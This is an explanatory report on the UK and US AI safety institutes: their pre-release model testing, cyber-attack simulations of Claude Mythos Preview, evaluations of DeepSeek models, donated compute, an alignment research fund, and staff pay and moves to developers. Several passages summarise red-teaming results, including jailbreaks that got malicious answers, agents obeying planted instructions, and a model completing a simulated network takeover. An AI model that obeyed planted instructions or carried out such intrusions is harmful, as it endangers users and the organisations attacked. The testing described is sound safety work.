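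These accounts come mainly from the companies, which published them on the same day in September 2025 and had an interest in looking responsible. The institutes endorsed them but added little detail. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes the improvements to CAISI's research with AISI and directs readers to the companies' posts. It is also unclear how much the institutes found that nobody else would have. OpenAI mentioned more than 5,000 hours of testing across three other campaigns, as well as further outside partners, and some of those testers might have found the same weaknesses.

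Successes like these may not be typical. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard, examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It extracted 1,120 findings, 179 of which met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific public response that the company credited to the finding. It found policy effects for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one of those effects was binding.

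The Belfer figure measures what companies publicly acknowledged, which is less than what they fixed. A developer that quietly repaired a flaw after a private report would count as not having responded, and much of the institutes' work is private. The sample also includes many evaluators that lack AISI's or CAISI's relationships with developers. The figure is still a problem for the argument that cooperation makes models safer, because that argument depends on developers repairing flaws, and in most cases outsiders cannot confirm that they did.

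### What AISI learned about Mythos Preview

AISI used its access to Claude Mythos Preview to measure the model's cyber capabilities, not to repair the model. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited who could use it. AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI staff first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

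Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, completed 16. The model could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes) in each attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit, so AISI expected a higher limit to produce better results.

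The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computing sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

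About a month later AISI tested a newer version. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that simulation before. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI was by then building harder tests with active defences because its existing ones were becoming too easy.

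AISI argues that repeated evaluations let governments track models' abilities over time and adjust their response, and the two Mythos tests are a good example. AISI needed the model from Anthropic, but its staff built the simulations themselves and can run them on any model they can access. Based on the April test, AISI publicly advised organisations to install security updates, control who can use a system and keep good logs. This was sound advice before anybody tested Mythos Preview, so the result mainly gave organisations a stronger reason to follow it soon.

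### Testing that needed no permission

In April 2026, CAISI staff tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from a Chinese company, by running it on cloud-based chips. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the work.

CAISI's staff concluded that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested that it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. CAISI's staff tested the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and chose the benchmarks before seeing any results. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were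 44% and 60%.

To combine such different tests, they adapted a method that examiners use for students. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and estimates the chance of success from the gap between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI then rescaled the ability scores so that every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time.

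CAISI's evaluation was thorough and independent, and it corrected DeepSeek's flattering account of its own product without DeepSeek's help. This was possible partly because DeepSeek had never seen some of the questions. Tests that CAISI develops jointly with Microsoft would be a less reliable check on Microsoft's own models, because a company that helps build a test can prepare for it, even unintentionally.

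CAISI has also tested safeguards in this way. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that outsiders had planted to divert them from the user's task.

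With an open model, testers have the white-box access that developers of closed models rarely grant. They can inspect its internal workings, retrain it to remove its refusals, and run it as often as they can afford. But the open models were weaker than the closed ones, and CAISI estimates that the best Chinese model is about eight months behind the frontier. An institute that could test only open models would be studying capabilities that the leading models had reached months earlier.

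Since institutes can also use closed models once they are on sale, the fairer comparison is with a competent team of customers. According to Charnock and colleagues, safeguards would hide the model's full abilities from such a team, and usage limits might prevent enough runs for a statistically reliable result. AISI's ten attempts at "The Last Ones" could have used up to a billion tokens in total, and they still left a wide margin of error. The developer might also ban the testers for the testing itself.

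### What access added

For an ordinary launch, pre-release access let institutes start testing a few days or weeks early. That is useful to officials who need to warn hospitals or banks, but an institute that started on release day would soon have caught up on most questions. Mythos Preview was different because customers could not just buy it. Without Anthropic's cooperation, AISI would have had no copy to test in April and would have had to rely on Anthropic's public statements. Access becomes more useful as developers restrict their strongest models to selected partners more often, but an institute gets none of this benefit if the developer does not select it.

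Pre-release access made the largest difference to how deeply the institutes understood models and their safeguards, and both the companies and the institutes describe this in detail. Customers cannot buy a version without safeguards, see a classifier's scores or read the rules that a monitor follows. Skilled testers can sometimes get past the safeguards on an ordinary version, as AISI's red team did in about six hours with an OpenAI chatbot, but the answers they extract may be worse than the model's best. An unprotected version gives a more reliable measure of the model's abilities in less time. The benefit lasts beyond the launch because what testers learn about one safeguard system helps them with the next.

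**Repairs before release.** Anthropic and OpenAI both described improvements that they made before launching products in 2025, so this benefit is real, but its size is unknown because neither company said how many of the weaknesses it fixed before release and how many afterwards. The ChatGPT Agent case shows that a developer can repair a product that runs on its own computers within a day, so finding a weakness in such a product late may do little harm if no attacker finds it first. Early discovery matters more when harm is hard to undo, as when a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. It matters most with open models, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

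Without pre-release access, AISI and CAISI could still have built their simulations, checked Chinese developers' claims and tested American products on release day. But they would have known much less about what the strongest closed models could do with their safeguards off, and had little chance to help design those safeguards.

### The models that nobody will list

All of this evidence comes from a small number of cases that companies or institutes chose to publish. Outsiders can easily find out how many frontier models were released, but not how many of them the institutes tested first, so it is hard for them to judge how often the arrangement worked.

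In January 2026 Narayan received a written question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or had access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities, but said AISI would publish results where it could. The policy is reasonable for unreleased models, since naming one would reveal a company's plans, but it is harder to see why the government could not publish a list some months after each launch.

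CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations includes work on models after release, and NIST has not said how many took place before. The number of different models evaluated is also unclear, because several of the evaluations might have covered versions of the same one.

The system cards that developers usually publish with each major model give another partial view. They describe the model's abilities, its risks and the tests behind those claims. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies who carried out the 519 evaluations cited in 75 such cards. Developers had done 68% of them internally, and the same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly. These counts include only disclosed tests. If a card does not mention AISI, the institute may never have had access to the model, or it may have tested the model and agreed not to disclose this.

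## How much compute was donated and who used it

The institutes get computing power and related help from four sources, which news reports often treat as one. AISI's largest source is a set of supercomputers that the British government pays for. The most publicized cloud credits from companies went to outside researchers, not to AISI's own testers.

| Resource | Who pays | Who uses it | Published value |
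|---|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputers | UK government | AISI, universities and companies | £225 million for one machine, but no figure for AISI's share |
| Model use during pre-release tests | The developer | Testers at AISI and CAISI | None |
| Cloud and model credits | Amazon Web Services and Anthropic | Researchers with grants from AISI's Alignment Project | Up to £5 million from Amazon, none from Anthropic |
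| Tools and labour | Security companies, non-profits and other institutes | AISI, CAISI and the partners themselves | None |

### Public supercomputers

The AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers built for AI research. One of them, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and has more than 5,400 Nvidia chips, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). The Treasury funded it through a grant that runs from October 2023 to December 2029 and covers hardware, the site, electricity and staff. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* lists research on the risks of frontier AI as one purpose of the grant, and the taskforce that became AISI as one of the public bodies it should serve.

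AISI has had its own share of the machine since the early plans. Slides from a workshop run by STFC (2024), a public research funder, list AISI's share beside those of the university and the national allocation schemes. In July 2025 the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guaranteed AISI a dedicated track, along with one for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. AISI decides which of its projects use the time. Ministers also planned to spend over £1 billion on expanding the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

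The government has not said how large AISI's share of Isambard-AI is. If the machine's price is spread over five years of operation, it comes to £45 million a year. A tenth of the machine, for example, would be worth about £4.5 million a year before electricity and staff, which is almost as much each year as Amazon's entire gift to the Alignment Project.

The machines also arrived late. In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn, a smaller cluster in Cambridge, offered limited early access on around 400 Intel chips, according to an answer Narayan gave to MPs (Parallel Parliament). AISI had been testing models since 2023, so it must have done its early work on other computers, probably rented.

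The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists the hardware companies AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners, but it is unclear whether any of them cut their prices.

AISI could use Isambard-AI to test open models such as DeepSeek's or to train small models for experiments, but it could not run an unreleased OpenAI model there unless OpenAI provided the weights.

### Model use during tests

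Testers' requests to a closed model run on the developer's computers. Developers have not published what this free use costs them.

Testing costs published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) give some indication of the amounts. In March 2026, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on hacking tests run with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI did not say who paid.

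A later AISI study used 78 short hacking tasks. Giving one model ten attempts at each task would cost about $7,800 at the average price per attempt, and less than $47,000 even if every attempt cost as much as the most expensive one. An institute with £66 million a year could easily pay that.

The cost of testing grows quickly as tasks get longer. Agents need thousands of tokens for a task that a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, according to *More compute, more capability* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). If 50 million tokens cost $60, one attempt at a billion-token task would cost $1,200, and ten attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $600,000 per model. That is under 1% of AISI's annual funding, but 6% of the budget of its US counterpart, CAISI, which has about $10 million a year. Testing ten models this way would take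 more than half of CAISI's budget. Free use of models is therefore worth much more to CAISI than to AISI.

Models perform worse when testers give them fewer tokens. In AISI's hacking tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, that estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours when the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. A developer could therefore make its model look weaker just by capping testers' usage. AISI has not reported a developer doing this.

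To reduce the compute its tests need, AISI released optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough (AISI). It is also working on ways to forecast a model's performance at high limits from runs that use less compute.

Before a model's release, its developer mainly provides permission to use it, since the compute provided with that access would be fairly cheap to replace, at least for AISI.

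### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers working on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund had over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) named the cloud company Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers. Grants would normally range from £50,000 to £1 million.

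By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added since the launch. Microsoft also joined but did not disclose its contribution, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*. Davidson's *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (2025) reported that Canada's institute gave up to $1 million for Canadian projects through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity.

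The AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, which it describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average was about £450,000 each. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford team is trying to make training more predictable.

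Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, grants go straight to the university, company or non-profit that employs the researcher. Nothing in the published terms directs the money or the credits to AISI's testing of frontier models. UKTN's headline, *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026), presented the pledges as money for AISI itself.

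AISI researchers spent about three or four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant to the fund improve a proposal, and they continue to advise the projects that won. In return, the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use what grantees invent, though grantees keep ownership. AISI's scientists also get to know the outside researchers, which may help AISI recruit.

Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits for grantees of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project. Anthropic announced in a post that it was contributing compute, but did not give a value (quoted in LatestLY, *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project To Contribute Compute Resources*). AISI told applicants that the programme had "a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers", and that they could ask for dedicated hardware if their work needed extra security (AI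 Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

These sums are small beside the companies' pledges to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which also bypass AISI.

### Whether the £27 million includes the credits

The £15 million that AISI offered for research proposals probably doesn't include Amazon's compute credits, although nobody has published accounts that would settle it. At the launch, the government listed grants, Amazon's credits and venture capital as separate kinds of support, and Davidson described the credits as coming "in addition" to the £15 million. AISI told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution" to successful proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes compute as an optional extra on top of a project's funding.

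The evidence that the £27 million includes compute credits is weaker. When AISI announced the funding, it said the money supported "people, time, compute and collaboration", but this could equally mean that grantees spend some of their cash on computing, which the rules allow.

If Amazon's credits are on top of the total, the fund is worth as much as £32 million, plus the value of Anthropic's compute. If the total already includes all of Amazon's credits, the cash could be as little as £22 million, and OpenAI's pledge would be a quarter of that cash. Either way, companies provided at least a fifth of the support. Their full share is unknown because Microsoft and Anthropic have not published amounts.

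Narayan told MPs in March 2026 that the consortium was distributing "up to" £27 million (Parallel Parliament), but AISI later said on its website that the first round had awarded over £27 million.

### A fund paid for by the companies AISI tests

AISI evaluates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and also runs an alignment research fund that depends partly on their donations. This could create a conflict of interest even if AISI itself receives none of the donations. Its staff care about alignment research, so they might be more reluctant to publish harsh findings about a donor's models if doing so could lose them the donor. A donor might also steer the research away from subjects that would embarrass it.

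The rules give funders some room to steer the research. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". AISI told applicants it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funder. Two of the fund's seven advisers had links to developers. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and Sydney Levine was a researcher at Google DeepMind.

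AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the panel that assessed full proposals was independent of the AISI staff who had helped write them. OpenAI said that its money did not influence the selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is plausible because AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI's pledge became public. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the fund from the start, so this argument does not apply to them.

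The winning projects also look like an odd choice for a company trying to buy influence. Much of the work is theoretical and will take years, and a study of incentives by economists at Yale poses little threat to developers. The fund therefore would not show whether a donor would tolerate a project that exposed faults in its products.

The objection is right about the arrangement, but the harm so far is probably small. AISI could easily remove most of the problem. A public research funder, such as coalition member UK Research and Innovation, could hold the companies' money and choose the projects. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy already administers OpenAI's grant, but AISI still runs the selection. AISI could also publish which funder paid for each project and bar companies from scoring applications.

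If the government replaced the companies' money with its own, it would have less public money for other things, and the researchers that money supports would be no better off. The government could afford to replace OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is less than a twentieth of the £120 million that the Chancellor added to AISI's funding in October 2026. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had already committed £59 million of public money to a similar programme, Safeguarded AI.

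### Cooperative research agreements in the United States

US agencies generally cannot supplement the money Congress gives them with outside contributions unless a law allows it. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 allows federal laboratories, including NIST, to accept contributions through cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a CRADA, a company or university can give a laboratory money, staff, equipment, services or intellectual property for specified research. The laboratory can offer all of these in return except money. It must protect the partner's trade secrets, and it can keep the results of the joint work confidential for up to five years.

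The Commerce Department used this form for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it launched in February 2024. The consortium had more than 200 members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as universities and civil society groups. NIST had asked applicants to describe the expertise, models, data, tools or facilities they could contribute. Members then joined working groups on subjects such as red-teaming, capability evaluations and AI-generated content.

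The members' publicly visible contribution is mostly staff time. NIST published the members' names, but there appears to be no public list of what each one supplied or what it was worth, so it is not publicly known how much compute, if any, the consortium received. A CRADA permits a company to donate compute, but it is not evidence that any company did.

With so many members, the consortium would probably suffer little from losing any one company. The government had more power over it than any member did. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

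### Tests and tools shared among institutes

Institutes also help one another test models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Around the same time, the international network of institutes ran its first joint exercise, led by the US, the UK and Singapore. The exercise tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. A further exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the cybersecurity work.

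These exercises mainly help institutes improve their testing methods. Two teams can give the same model the same test and get different scores because they worded the instructions differently or allowed different numbers of attempts. By comparing how they ran the test, they can find out which differences matter. Smaller institutes also get to use tests they lack the staff to build.

AISI gives away its Inspect software, and outside volunteers add tests to it. In 2024 AISI also offered to buy or license agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, for use with Inspect (AI Security Institute). For its study of token limits, AISI combined data on its own 78 hacking tasks with data on 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator. For the joint study in March, Irregular ran its own private tasks, some of which cost close to $100 per attempt.

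Nobody has estimated what any of this help is worth. Help from partners creates less dependence than help from developers, because the partners need the results too and a partner that leaves cannot take back software that everyone has already copied.

### What would stop if the donations ended

If Amazon withdrew its credits, grantees would lose up to £5 million of computing. They could buy cloud computing with their grants instead, but the fund would then support somewhat less research. Without OpenAI's money, the fund would have supported about 12 fewer projects of average size. AISI would continue testing frontier models in either case.

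In February 2026, ministers promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026)). AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants (AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). AISI continued to test new models that autumn, including GPT-6 Astra.

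Losing its share of the public supercomputers would be harder on AISI, because it would have to rent chips for its work on open models and for its own experiments, or do less of both. Ministers control that share, so AISI depends on the government for it rather than on companies.

If developers began charging for tests, AISI could probably pay, while CAISI would have to ask Congress for more money or run fewer and shorter tests. Donated compute has therefore done little to make AISI dependent on companies, and losing access to a developer's model would hurt it much more than being charged for tests.

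## Who works at the institutes and what they are paid

AISI could afford to replace most of the compute that companies give it, but money helps it less in hiring specialists. Frontier developers also want to hire people who know how to test frontier models, and civil service pay rules stop AISI from matching their offers. AISI has found ways around some of these rules, but it still relies on staff who could earn more elsewhere, and some of them have worked for the companies whose models they test.

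### Base salary and technical allowance

A British civil servant's base salary depends on grade, and the grades that the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for its researchers pay between about £40,000 and £75,000. AISI adds a technical allowance to this. According to its *Careers* page, the allowance is part of regular pay, and staff can spend it however they like.

The highest package in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert, from 2025, was £145,000. The base was £68,770 and the allowance was £76,230, or 53% of the total. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert gives the bands for September 2026:

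| Level | Total salary | Base, 2025 | Allowance, 2025 | Base, September 2026 | Allowance, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
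| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Total pay did not change between the two years. Levels 5 and 6 already had the same range in August 2024, when the AI Safety Institute advertised a senior research post at £105,000 to £135,000. Base pay rose at every level, by 8.5% at the top and 11.6% at the bottom, probably because of general civil service pay rises. AISI reduced the allowance by the same amount in pounds, so by September 2026 the allowance made up 49% of the top package.

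A new Level 7 researcher was therefore offered the same £145,000 in 2026 as in 2025, although prices had risen. Only AISI's yearly pension contribution increased, by about £1,700 to £21,600, because AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance.

Most recruits earn less than the top figure. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning. It told applicants to expect Level 4, or perhaps Level 5 if they were exceptional. Those levels pay £85,000 to £115,000 and are for people with a record of published research or similar work.

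AISI's leaders seem to doubt that the allowance is enough. The institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert, also from 2026, was for someone to work on the allowance, on keeping staff, and on "non-standard reward approaches". It called these top priorities for the director and chief technical officer. The job paid £44,620, close to the Level 4 base salary, with no allowance. A technical specialist on a similar base would earn about twice as much with the allowance.

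### Estimating the pay that staff give up

Pay forgone is easy to define but hard to measure. For one person over one year:

*F* = *D* − (*S* + 0.2897 × *B*)

*D* is what a frontier developer would pay, including bonuses and shares. *S* is the AISI salary, including the allowance. *B* is the base salary, on which AISI pays its pension contribution.

Two invented cases show how much the result depends on *D*. A researcher who accepts £95,000 at the top of Level 4 and turns down an offer worth £300,000 forgoes about £191,000 a year, after counting a pension contribution of about £13,700. A Level 7 researcher who turns down £1 million forgoes £855,000 in salary, or about £833,000 after counting the pension.

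If 100 specialists each gave up £191,000 a year, they would in effect contribute £19 million, or 29% of AISI's annual £66 million. This is an illustration, because nobody has published the offers that AISI's staff turned down, including the multimillion ones. Developers often publish salary ranges in job adverts, but these usually leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

Even with good data on offers, the estimate would need several corrections. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell and can lose value. Some of AISI's researchers come from universities, and those who had no offer from a developer may have had a pay rise. A year or two at AISI might also lead to a better-paid job later, which would offset some of the pay they gave up.

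Besides pay, AISI advertises early access to several frontier models, plenty of compute, and freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product. If developers withdrew the early access, AISI would also lose one of its main attractions for staff.

### Hiring without open competition

The law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them or for government employment schemes.

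AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting a job within about a week of applying. DSIT, then AISI's parent department, argued that the team had to be set up quickly and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the solution was "class approvals", which let AISI recruit a small number of people as exceptions if the posts and the way it filled them met agreed conditions.

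Those conditions included technical and behavioural interviews. AISI also had to report regularly on the exceptions, which the Commission monitored. When the reports gave the Commission enough confidence, it expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

AISI described one such contract, in an advert from August 2024, as "Temporary (not fair and open)" and offered 12 to 24 months. But it did advertise the job publicly, and applicants faced a coding test, a take-home test and several interviews. AISI also seems to recruit through full open competition, which it promised in other adverts, including *Research Scientist, AISI* from April 2026.

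The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for directors and more senior officials (Pay Band 2 and above). A Level 7 researcher's base salary is well below that pay band, so the public list would leave out most of the specialists AISI hires by exception. The Commission has not said how many people AISI has recruited under class approvals.

Contracts of 12 to 24 months also affect staff independence, because staff have to look for their next job while still testing models, and the developers of those models are among the most likely employers.

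### Federal pay and hiring at CAISI

CAISI is part of NIST, which has its own system of broad pay bands and can be flexible about starting salaries. But ordinary salaries are still subject to the federal ceiling, which was just under $200,000 in 2026. Agencies can add recruitment and retention bonuses, usually of up to a quarter of basic pay, but a separate cap limits most employees' total pay to about $250,000 a year. It is not publicly known how often CAISI pays these bonuses.

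At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £145,000 is about $188,000. The two institutes can offer their specialists roughly similar salaries, and CAISI could offer more with a bonus. CAISI's budget is a bigger constraint than its salaries. Fifty specialists at $200,000 each would use its entire $10 million, leaving nothing for compute, equipment or managers.

The US also has an exception to normal recruitment. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, gave agencies "direct-hire authority" for several kinds of AI post. Agencies still have to announce the vacancy, but they can appoint a qualified candidate without ranking the applicants or giving military veterans the usual preference.

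AISI has an advantage over CAISI in recruitment because it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. US agencies can generally appoint only American citizens and nationals to ordinary civil service posts. Many leading AI researchers in the US are foreign, so this excludes a good part of the people CAISI might want. AISI also tried to recruit in the US, announcing plans in May 2024 for an office in San Francisco, where many of the developers are based.

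### Staff who came from developers

AISI advertises that its staff include senior researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but it has not published how many of its more than 100 technical staff came from each. Named cases show the kinds of job these researchers took.

AISI announced Geoffrey Irving's appointment as research director in February 2024, while Irving was still working for Google DeepMind, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). Irving started in April and became chief scientist. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance work and left in 2023 for the new British institute, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. She became its chief technology officer and, from August 2025, also advised the prime minister on AI. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists Pawan Mudigonda as a research director.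 Mudigonda was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms.

Similarly, Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI working on the alignment of language models, became the US institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had also been a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and gave up that position to join the institute.

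University professors have held AISI's other top research posts. Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, both from Oxford, became research directors, and Gal has since left. None of AISI's three directors came from a frontier developer. The first, Oliver Ilott, was an official who was later promoted within DSIT. His interim successor, Adam Beaumont, had been head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). He had advised the government on AI and founded a company that managed household bills.

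Former developer staff have therefore had much more influence over what AISI researches than over how it is run. A director without a technical background can overrule a chief scientist on whether to publish a report but may not notice that a test is missing.

### Secondments

There appears to be no public count of AISI's secondees. Most of the published terms cover people from elsewhere in the public sector. Civil servants in other departments can join only on loan, and employees of certain other public bodies can join on secondment. In 2024 AISI also planned secondments with Canada's institute.

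According to the August 2024 advert, applicants who did not meet the nationality rules might be able to join AISI on secondment from their current employer or a third party. In principle, a private employer such as an AI developer could have lent AISI an engineer this way and kept paying the engineer's salary. There is no public record that any developer did.

The evidence of company secondments concerns DSIT, AISI's former parent department, rather than AISI itself. techUK's *DSIT opportunities* describes 25 places for technology specialists from industry to work part-time in government for 12 months. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and Faculty, a British AI company, had all placed staff in DSIT. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant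 leading the government's AI programme and then seconded that person back to the same job.

These postings matter for AISI mainly because DSIT set AISI's budget and its policy towards developers until July 2026. They are poor evidence about AISI's testers, who worked in a different team on different questions.

US law makes it difficult for a company to lend staff to CAISI. The main scheme for temporary postings to federal agencies covers universities, state and local governments and some non-profits, but not ordinary companies. Another law generally bars outside employers from paying federal employees for their government work. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to work at CAISI would therefore normally have to leave OpenAI first.

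### Departures to developers

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. The institute had signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI six months before she left. These agreements were among its main achievements under her leadership, so her move was bound to raise the question of whether she had favoured Anthropic, though it does not show that she did.

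The best-known people to leave AISI are Irving and Leung. Irving co-founded Resolution. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office. She remained AISI's vice-chair.

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the role. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that affected Anthropic specifically rather than the whole sector.

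Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused a bigger argument, although he did not run AISI. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and chaired ARIA, the public agency that funds ambitious research, including work on AI safety. According to the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They decided in August that he could continue to chair ARIA if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

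Clifford's appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in its *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that holding both the Anthropic job and the ARIA chair created "a clear conflict of interest". She called the Anthropic job a global lobbying role. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work.

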